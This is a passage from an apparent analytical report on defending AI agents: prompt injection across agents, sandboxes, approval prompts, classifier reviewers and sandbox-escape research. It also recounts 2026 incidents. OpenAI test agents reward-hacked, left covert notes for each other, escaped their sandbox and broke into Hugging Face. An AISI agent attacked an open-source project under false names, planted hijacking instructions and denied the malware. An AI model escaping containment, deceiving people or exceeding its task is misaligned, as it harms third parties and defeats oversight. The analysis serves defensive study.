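Hostile content on a web page can make the quarantined model misread the screen and so send the agent down the wrong branch of the plan, although it can't add a step. For example, the agent might click an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. Policies help little here because a click, unlike a call to `send_email`, can do almost anything depending on where it lands. Foerster and colleagues conclude that any defence against this attack will be probabilistic.

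### Agents that give work to other agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each of them uses CaMeL. In their test, a user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent coordinated the work, another read the database and a third sent messages. The researchers planted a hostile instruction in the database.

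The first two agents kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its written request to the messaging agent, which treats such requests as coming from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model therefore trusted the hostile instruction. It wrote a plan that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

Multi-CaMeL fixes this by keeping the labels when data pass between agents. An agent sends its instructions and any untrusted values separately, and the receiving agent's privileged model sees only the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% may understate the risk of protecting each agent separately, since an attacker who knew about the weakness would target it.

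### Information-flow control in products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES in May as an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. This version treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite default, under which a program gets no access until someone grants it. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should treat unlabelled tools as untrusted instead.

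Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a similar experiment in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that developers run from the command line. GitHub's tool server can now label material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. The agent can then refuse to post publicly after reading both kinds, which would block the theft of private code that Willison described. But the labels will be wrong if an employee has copied a stranger's text into a private repository. The feature is off by default and doesn't yet cover every tool.

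These labels can also prevent harm when there is no attacker. In one of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, only people who received both may read its reply:

$$\{\text{Alex, Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex, Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}$$

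Marco isn't in that set, so the software won't send the reply to him without asking Alex.

Google has used part of the idea in Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a "User Alignment Critic" partly inspired by the dual-model pattern and CaMeL. The critic is a separate model that receives a description of each proposed action, but not the web page, and vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. Google Cloud lists it among the protections for Chrome's auto browse feature.

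Chrome's main model still reads the page before choosing each action, so the critic doesn't provide CaMeL's guarantee. A hostile page can influence what the agent proposes, and the critic, which is another model, partly determines whether the action goes ahead. Chrome also uses some checks in ordinary software. One stops the agent from opening web addresses that aren't publicly known, because opening a made-up address could send private data to the site's owner.

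## Sandboxes and permissions for coding agents

CaMeL's policies work best when each tool does one thing, such as sending an email. A coding agent's main tool is the shell, which runs typed commands, and a single command can delete a folder, install software or upload a file. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex often run on a developer's own computer, alongside passwords and company code. Nobody can write a policy for every command these agents might need. Anthropic and OpenAI instead use a sandbox to limit what any command can reach, and have a person or another model approve riskier actions.

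### How Claude Code's sandbox works

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, published in October 2025, describes a sandbox in which commands can change files only inside the project folder and can reach the internet only through a proxy. The proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, checks each address against a list of allowed sites and prompts the user about new ones.

A coding agent's sandbox needs to limit both the sites that commands can reach and the files they can change. If commands could reach any site, a hijacked agent could upload the user's private keys. If they could change any file, the agent could break out of the sandbox and then use the network freely.

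The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits, through Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. These limits also apply to every program that a command starts, so an agent can't get around them by writing a script and running it. This is close to Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor check every access.

The safest way to protect a credential is to keep it out of the sandbox. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the agent gets a limited credential, while the credential for the user's GitHub account stays outside. A proxy checks that the agent is sending code only to the permitted branch and then attaches the real credential. An attacker who controls the agent can't steal the real credential, because the agent never has it, but could still send bad code to that branch.

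A test in February 2026 illustrated why Anthropic wants limits of this kind. One of its researchers sent an employee an ordinary-looking email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine steps, the prompt told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier looking for departures from the user's wishes had no departure to detect. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* concludes that only the environment could have stopped this theft, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of reach.

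Claude Code's built-in sandbox has a large gap. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, it confines shell commands, but hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) and the servers that connect Claude Code to other tools still run with the user's ordinary rights. To confine these too, a developer has to run all of Claude Code inside a sandbox, container or virtual machine.

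### What an escape would require

Types of isolation differ mainly in how much of the host computer they share. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests for files, memory and network connections.

| Isolation | What separates the agent from the computer | What an escape would require |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Rules that the computer's own kernel applies to the agent's programs | A gap in the rules or a flaw in the kernel |
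| Container | The same kernel, which gives the programs their own view of files, processes and network | A flaw in the kernel, or a setting that exposes something outside |
| Container with gVisor | A substitute kernel, which handles most requests before the real one sees them | Usually a flaw in gVisor and another in what lies beneath it |
| Virtual machine | A separate kernel, running on simulated hardware | Usually control of that kernel, then a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that simulates the hardware |

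A micro virtual machine, or microVM, is a virtual machine stripped down to start quickly. Escaping from one requires much the same as escaping from a full virtual machine. Anthropic says a dedicated virtual machine provides the strongest separation and takes the most work to set up.

Anthropic uses gVisor containers for code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chatbot, and a process sandbox for Claude Code. For Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, it chose a virtual machine, because people who don't program can't be expected to judge whether a command is dangerous. But any failure during startup of the virtual machine made Cowork unusable, so Anthropic moved the software that runs the agent outside and kept only code execution inside. Companies also complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. For now, they have to rely on logs that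 they retrieve afterwards.

So far, Anthropic has had no trouble with the hypervisor or gVisor. Its most consequential failure came from a proxy that it had written itself. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so their address was on the allowed list. An outside researcher showed that a hostile file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files to the attacker's account on those servers. The proxy let the files through because the address was on the list. EchoLeak had got past Copilot's address list in much the same way.

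Anthropic now lets through only requests that carry the credential it issued to that virtual machine. Allowing a site means allowing everything that anyone can do through it, but the company had thought of its list of allowed sites as a set of safe destinations. A microVM would not have helped, because the attack didn't involve an escape.

### Approval prompts that nobody reads

Claude Code launched with a simpler defence. It could read files freely but had to ask the user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Within weeks, people were paying less attention to these permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them. They are more selective about larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the permission prompts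 entirely.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the experiment changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers may do better on their own machines, because the testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful.

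One remedy is to ask users for approval less often. Claude Code can run commands inside its sandbox without approval, and it prompts the user only when a command needs something outside. Anthropic found that this cut prompts by 84% in its own use. Developers who see fewer prompts might read them, but the 84% figure doesn't measure how much harm was prevented.

### A second model that reviews actions

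Some useful tasks, such as publishing code or changing a company's servers, require access outside the sandbox. In Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, a second model decides whether to allow such actions. Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains how auto mode reviews an agent's actions. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without review. Shell commands and most other actions go to a classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, the same model reasons at more length and makes the final decision. The agent gets the reason for any refusal and can look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the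 user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent's explanations therefore can't lead it to a bad decision, and a hostile web page can't influence it directly. But without labels like CaMeL's, it has no record of where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier has no way to check whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

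Anthropic's first figures show what the longer reasoning gains and loses:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 from real use) | Overeager actions missed (52 from real use) | Data thefts missed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised, such as using a password the agent happened to find. With both stages, the classifier wrongly blocks one harmless action in 250, which is tolerable when the agent can try something else. It misses 17% of overeager actions, which is worse. That figure is also less certain because it comes from about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

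In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user. A developer who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The assistant that cancelled two meetings to clear a backlog made the same kind of mistake.

In the August experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, far more than the human testers did. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while they blocked only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. An inattentive person adds almost nothing to the classifier, though someone who sees only a few difficult cases might add more.

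It is harder to judge how well the classifier handles deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of these to improve the classifier. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed among those Anthropic had never seen, which suggests a real improvement. But nobody reports how well the improved version would perform if Apollo adapted its attacks to it, as Nasr and colleagues did with the twelve defences they tested.

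Anthropic also paid the company Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex in July 2026. The company ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the second model prevented most of the successful attacks. In Claude Code, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with the permission checks off, which left the second model almost nothing to prevent. The absence of successful attacks in auto mode mostly reflects the main model's resistance to these particular attacks, which the testers had developed against an older Claude model. OpenAI has since changed Auto-review, so the comparison may be out of date.

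Auto mode is a behaviour-level defence. Anthropic says in its documentation that auto mode is not an isolation boundary and recommends adding one for unattended work. The company also advises people to check high-stakes changes themselves. This is sensible advice, but it depends on people reading more carefully than most of the 1,053 testers did.

### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) describes seven ways around the limits on four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells a product to detect this kind of problem.

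In almost every case, the agent got around the sandbox without breaking it, by writing something that a trusted program outside later ran or treated as safe. Software projects contain many files that control what other programs do, for example when a developer opens the project in an editor. An agent with permission to edit the project can edit those files too. The editor then acts on them with the developer's full rights, which makes it a confused deputy.

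The other findings had different causes. Three of the products let the agent reach a background service that had much wider access to the computer than the agent did. Codex let one command run without approval because the command's name suggested it only displayed information, although some forms of it could do more. Antigravity's macOS sandbox allowed everything except what its designers had listed, so anything they forgot to list remained open. Saltzer and Schroeder had advised designers to start from no access for this reason.

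Cohen and colleagues conclude that the boundary must include everything the agent can write that other programs will trust. This matters when choosing between the options in the table above. A developer might run an agent in the strongest virtual machine available, share the project folder with it, and then open that folder in an editor outside. Even if the virtual machine works perfectly, the agent's files can still direct a program running with the developer's rights.

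Anthropic had a related problem in its own product, Claude Code. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code acted on a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the folder. It now waits for the user's answer before acting on them. The company's stand-alone sandbox also blocks the agent from changing several files of this kind. On Linux, however, the sandbox only identifies the files to protect when it starts, so any that the agent creates later are unprotected. Anthropic therefore tells developers to review what the agent wrote during an unattended session.

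The vendors disagreed about how serious Pillar's findings were. Cursor fixed the flaws in its product. OpenAI fixed the command that skipped approval, and paid a reward for it as a high-severity bug. Miner (2026) reports in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* that OpenAI treated the report about the background service as informational, and that the Gemini CLI team referred Pillar to its documentation. Google praised the quality of both Antigravity reports but downgraded them because it thought the flaws were hard to exploit. Pillar's posts list no fix for either.

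Google argues that a developer first has to trust a hostile project. Pillar replies, in The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, that developers do this every day. I think Pillar has the stronger argument, even allowing for its commercial interest. Developers download strangers' code all the time, and an agent will read the instructions in it even if the developer doesn't.

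### Claude Mythos 5.2 in a weakened sandbox

Anthropic has tested how often its models break out of a sandbox when they can. It deliberately weakened a sandbox and recorded whether the model used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios in November 2026. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

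A model can escape a sandbox without any attacker. Anthropic says that its models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and that more capable models are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is a large improvement, and it reduces the harm from mistakes in the sandbox. If one task in 100 ran in a sandbox with a gap like those in the test, and the models behaved as they did there, Mythos 5 would go outside the sandbox in about 39 of every 10,000 tasks and Mythos 5.2 in about three. That difference could justify interrupting the user less often, or worrying less about a possible misconfigured setting.

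It can't justify removing the sandbox. If an agent met such a gap in each of 100 tasks, with an independent 3.1% risk each time, it would have about a 96% chance of going outside at least once.

Real tasks may give the model less reason to use the gap than the test did, so the rate does not predict how often it will do so in practice. The test also involved no attacker. An attacker who hijacks the agent would tell it to use the gap, and the phished employee's copy of Claude Code did what the attacker wanted in 24 of 25 cases.

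Mythos 5.2's output expressed suspicion of being tested more often than that of other recent Claude models. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic thinks this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, so some of the improvement might disappear outside the laboratory. A sandbox without the gap would still restrict the model, because the operating system applies the same rules whether or not the model infers that it is being tested.

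### The confinement problem

Even a sandbox without flaws may let information out. The computer scientist Butler Lampson (1973) explained why in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure the program can't pass the data to that person.

The first step is to block the program's files and messages, but it could still leak information in other ways. If it sends its owner a bill for each use, it could encode information in the amount. It could also alternate between heavy and light computation, and another program on the same machine could read the pattern by measuring its own slowdown. Lampson called this last kind of channel covert because nobody meant it to carry information.

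Covert channels are slow, but they can still leak a short secret. At one yes-or-no signal every ten seconds, a program could send a 256-bit encryption key in about 43 minutes. A coding agent that can contact an approved site could leak data in a similar way, because the timing and order of harmless requests can carry a message. The proxy would detect nothing wrong with any of the requests. Such leaks take more effort than the upload through Anthropic's own servers, and an attacker will usually have easier options.

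Lampson considered total isolation, in which the program may not call on any other program, and thought it impractical. Where closing a covert channel would have too many drawbacks, he suggested limiting how much information it could carry. A developer can partly do this by letting the agent reach fewer sites and keeping valuable secrets out of the sandbox. But the agent's main output is code, which is useful only if the developer takes it out of the sandbox and runs it.

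## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Pillar's researchers looked for trusted programs that would let an agent get around its sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI's models found one during a test. They used it to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI detected them on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began.

Most of what is known comes from a technical report that OpenAI published in August. The security company CrowdStrike helped check the main findings, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour separately. The report's criticisms of OpenAI's research network and handling of alerts are easy to believe because they reflect badly on the company. Its claims about how well OpenAI's product safeguards would have worked need more scrutiny, because the company sells those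 products.

### The tests and the package service

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI turned off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. These classifiers flag high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe, which would have interfered with the test. The agents also ran without the products' system prompts and automatic reviewers.

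Safety therefore depended mainly on the sandbox. Each agent worked in its own container, and OpenAI blocked direct connections to the internet. Because programming tasks often need extra software, the agents could use Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory could fetch packages from the internet, and many agents used the same credential to access it.

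An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, carried out most of the break-in. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated some of the steps while running with reduced safeguards.

### Which boundary failed at each step

| Date | What the agents achieved | Boundary that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began leaving notes for each other in the package service | The separation between agents, who shared a service and a credential that let them write to it |
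| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | The network block, which covered the containers but not what the service would fetch for them |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights over the service | The service's own access control, through a previously unknown flaw |
| 8 July | Reached the internet and rebuilt the message board after OpenAI had repaired the service | The network block and the separation between agents, by new routes |
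| 9 July | Gained full control of the virtual machine that held the test sandbox | The sandbox itself |
| 9 July | Took over an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud service | The customer's access control, because the application required no login |
| 10 July | Found 14 working Hugging Face credentials | The secrecy of the credentials, which were already public |
| 11–13 July | Ran commands on 41 of the server programs that process Hugging Face's datasets, and copied four private code repositories | Hugging Face's separation between those programs and the rest of its systems |
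| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | The container around the package service, through a publicly known flaw |

The network block and the separation between agents both depended on the package service, which connected the agents to the internet and to each other, so a single weak point defeated both. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet directly, and the agent then went through the service. Like Hardy's compiler, the service was a confused deputy because it used its own access on behalf of programs that had none.

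The agents left notes on the message board without exploiting a flaw, because OpenAI had given them permission to use the service.

Anderson wanted the mechanism that enforces a boundary to be small enough for engineers to test completely. OpenAI had in effect made a large commercial product part of its boundary, and OpenAI's agents found several flaws in the product that its makers didn't know about.

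Once inside Hugging Face, the agents went from one server program to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. But Modal says nobody broke its platform's isolation, and Hugging Face's systems denied one GPT-5.6 agent's requests for wider access. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

### Warnings from May to July

In late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team observed an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. The team "did nothing about it", according to Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026).

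On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents then sent the service so much traffic that it failed on 4 July. The next day, responders found an administrator account that no employee had created. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known routes. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

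According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, even though other staff had seen it in May and again in June.

The delay may also have affected the research model, which OpenAI had trained while agents had an unofficial message board and internet access. Rebuilding the service erased the old messages but not what the model had learned, and agents running on that model restarted the board. OpenAI later found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply in one of the model's training runs.

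Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data were safe.

On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's security tool detected unusual use of the package service's credentials. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of a machine in a research cluster and created a new administrator account. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident.

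OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called the incident "the first autonomous agent cyber attack". He asked OpenAI to release the details and provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

OpenAI's security tools detected serious trouble two weeks before the break-in. Stopping the run on 27 June would have helped more than better detection would have.

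### Why the agents kept going

The harm in this incident came from how OpenAI's models pursued an assigned task. No outsider had hijacked them, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. The email assistant that cancelled two meetings to clear a backlog caused harm in the same way.

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from the unsolved group was therefore far more likely to come up than one of the other 700:

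$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

Some of the 198 tasks may have been impossible, since ExploitGym had said that a fraction of its tasks might be. OpenAI had trained the research model to keep working for a long time. Agents that reasoned more were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board.

Training had also rewarded cheating, known as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in an unintended way. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common during one training run.

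According to OpenAI, most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. But they had read online that ExploitGym's grader also checks how an agent found the flag, so they broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would satisfy this check. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include that check, so the agents gained no points from the attack.

Some agents objected in their written reasoning. One noted that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Their refusals did little to protect Hugging Face, because the credentials and methods stayed on the board, where other agents could still use them.

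### What OpenAI's later tests measured

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether its product safeguards would have changed the outcome. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI calls several of them preliminary, and each is either a measured rate or a reconstruction of past events.

In one experiment, OpenAI reran models on ExploitGym with the system prompt and harness from a product. The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. With these additions, the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. The technical report lists the harness as ChatGPT's in one place and Codex's in another.

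That is a large improvement for a behaviour-level defence, but a ratio alone doesn't show how many failures remain. If, for illustration, 10% of unprotected runs compromised something outside the task, a hundredfold reduction would bring that to 0.1%. If OpenAI then ran all 898 tasks once and the runs were independent, the probability of at least one compromise would still be about 59%.

A single agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials, and posting them gave every agent on the board the same access. When agents can share what they find, one compromise may be enough to give them all access, so the most successful agent matters more than the average one.

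OpenAI also ran Codex's Auto-review on records from the incident. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.

Flagging most dangerous actions could be enough to catch a long attack. If the reviewer flagged 60% of them and its misses were independent, it would miss ten in a row in about one of every 10,000 runs. But its misses may well not be independent, because a reviewer that fails to recognise one kind of attack will probably miss it every time. A replay also can't show what the agents would have done after a refusal. They had spent weeks finding ways around refusals, and might have tried to get around a live reviewer too.

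Johann Rehberger, a prompt injection researcher, has since attacked a similar reviewer, Claude Code's auto mode, and claims that his attack works 80% of the time (Willison, 2026). In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

OpenAI's third claim is that the monitoring system it had in use by August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Such monitors read a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. At the time of the incident, OpenAI used them on much of its training and internal coding, but not on these evaluations.

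This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote that its task had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. But OpenAI had used its investigation to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so the incident isn't an independent test of them. The monitors would also be less useful with a model whose written reasoning revealed less.

OpenAI's staff had already investigated the 27 June alert correctly and let the run continue. Another alert a day before the break-in would have protected Hugging Face only if they had responded to it differently.

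### Independent layers

OpenAI's main technical change is to surround risky work with several layers, so that no single failure lets an agent out. The benefit depends on how the layers fail:

$$P(\text{A and B fail}) = P(\text{A fails}) \times P(\text{B fails} \mid \text{A fails})$$

If two layers each fail against 5% of attacks and their failures are independent, 0.25% of attacks get past both. If the same flaw makes both layers fail, 5% get through, the same as with one layer.

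OpenAI's July defences were closer to the second case. The network block and the separation between agents shared the package service. The monitoring wasn't fully separate either, because the secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the security monitoring tool.

OpenAI removed the package service from this research environment and began requiring virtual machines for risky or untrusted code. It is adding two separate sets of network controls, one around each sandbox and one around the whole cluster. A program that takes over its sandbox shouldn't be able to change either set. High-risk work isn't allowed to reach the internet directly or through another service, although some of it can use cached web material.

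The ban on indirect routes addresses the main design mistake of the spring, when OpenAI controlled the agents' own connections but not those of a service they could use. The ban will be hard to enforce completely. Lampson warned about channels that nobody meant to carry information, and almost every service that answers a request can become one. Green reports that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after someone caught an agent using the internet's address lookup system to reach an outside chatbot.

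OpenAI is also developing tools that use its own models to regularly simulate attacks on its research network, and it aims to make these tests more autonomous and continuous. Continuous testing would suit a system that changes often, because a boundary that held last month may fail after an unrelated update.

### Monitoring with the power to stop a run

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The rule also covers all other tool use by the stronger Astra models. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a problem, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour.

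The more important change is that OpenAI expects those staff to pause the work unless they can establish, within 30 minutes of a severe alert, that it is false. On 27 June, responders had instead needed a reason to stop the run. OpenAI is also building software that would end an evaluation if nobody answered the alert.

The 30-minute limit still allows a fast agent to do damage. On 19 July, the agents took 76 minutes to get from reading the stored secrets to full control of the cluster machine. A pause half an hour after the first alert that day would have stopped them before they did either. If the alert had come later in the attack, or if notifying staff had taken the full 30 minutes and staff had taken another 30 to decide, the agents might have finished.

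False alarms will make the rule harder to follow. As with Anthropic's classifiers, even an accurate monitor may flag many harmless runs, and each pause delays research. If false alarms make staff stop runs every night, they may start dismissing alerts as readily as Claude Code's users approve its permission prompts.

In October 2026, METR reported that outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, which OpenAI has since widened.

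OpenAI is also changing how it trains models. It now rewards them for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and it is building exercises that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. This training addresses the cause of the incident more directly than a stronger sandbox does, and makes another break-out less likely, though still possible.

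### Whether a sandbox is enough

Many AI safety researchers see the incident as a failure of alignment, the effort to make models pursue what their developers intend. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between this view and the cybersecurity community's.

The security specialist Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, puts most of the blame on the sandbox. He thinks an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped in much the same way, and that the escape surprises only people who assumed OpenAI had "sounder sandboxes". Some evidence supports this view. The agents shared a credential and could reach a service with internet access, and Green points out that OpenAI rebuilt that service without fixing a weeks-old flaw in the machine's operating system.

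Anthropic's experience also supports Ptacek. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems or otherwise acted on the open internet. Claude was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection open, so Claude didn't have to escape from anything. The six runs harmed real organisations even though they made up only about one in 23,500 of those reviewed.

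But a sound sandbox is harder to build than Ptacek's remark may suggest. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a blog post from the security company Trail of Bits about a test in which GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped an ordinary virtual machine often enough to remove the tester's doubts. The tester concluded that off-the-shelf virtual machines give such an agent too much to attack, and that even an innocuous feature such as a display gives it more.

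This makes it less useful to rank sandboxes by what an escape requires. A virtual machine is still harder to escape from than a container, but escaping depends on finding a flaw, and these models are good at finding flaws. OpenAI's response to the incident included micro virtual machines, which have fewer features to attack. The test is a reason to combine them with separate network controls, as OpenAI is doing, and to remove whatever the task doesn't need.

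Green, who describes his essay as an attempt to referee other people's arguments, points to a risk that would remain even if every sandbox worked perfectly. Agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared package store, and those instructions changed what other agents did. He argues that replacing the test agents with personal assistants, and the package store with email and shared documents, gives "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs" (a worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next).

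OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on self-copying prompt injections, although Green says nobody has seen this outside a laboratory. A sandbox around each assistant wouldn't stop these injections from spreading, because an assistant has to read messages from other people and their agents. Stopping them would take something like CaMeL's separation of untrusted text from the choice of actions.

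The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) also distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource, which sandboxing controls, and what the agent may do there, which it does not. OpenAI meant its agents to reach the package service, so the network rule was working as designed when they connected. Limiting each agent to downloading approved packages, with no permission to write, would have prevented the first message board. It might not have prevented the later one, because the agents found a way to write without the shared credential.

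Ptacek is probably right that this particular sandbox was weak, and OpenAI's changes should make a repeat much harder. But a better sandbox may not be enough for the next model. A sandbox can guarantee that a process won't reach the internet only if the software it relies on has no exploitable flaws, and models are getting better at finding such flaws.

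## The UK AI Security Institute incident of July 2026

A week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of their sandbox, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its own tests had targeted real people. AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not have to break out.

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in ten runs between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Like OpenAI, AISI had turned off the models' hacking classifiers for the test.

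Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs (21%). Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and both of its actions came from that run. The other five models never went beyond their tasks, but their 44 combined runs are too few to rule out a rate of 6%.

The 21% is uncertain too, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and reused its accounts. According to OpenAI, Sol used a GitHub credential that another company's agent had left in public. The agents ran in separate virtual machines but could communicate through GitHub, much as OpenAI's agents had through the package service.

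### The attack on an open-source project

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 searched the internet for words connected with the exercise, found an open-source project and wrongly treated it as part of the exercise. The Record reported that the project's maintainers had no connection to the test. The agent submitted a change containing malicious code to the project, in an attempted supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust.

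Over roughly a day and a half, the agent invented people to vouch for the change and emailed the maintainers under false names, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. It also planted instructions meant to hijack other people's coding assistants. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to post a supposedly independent review.

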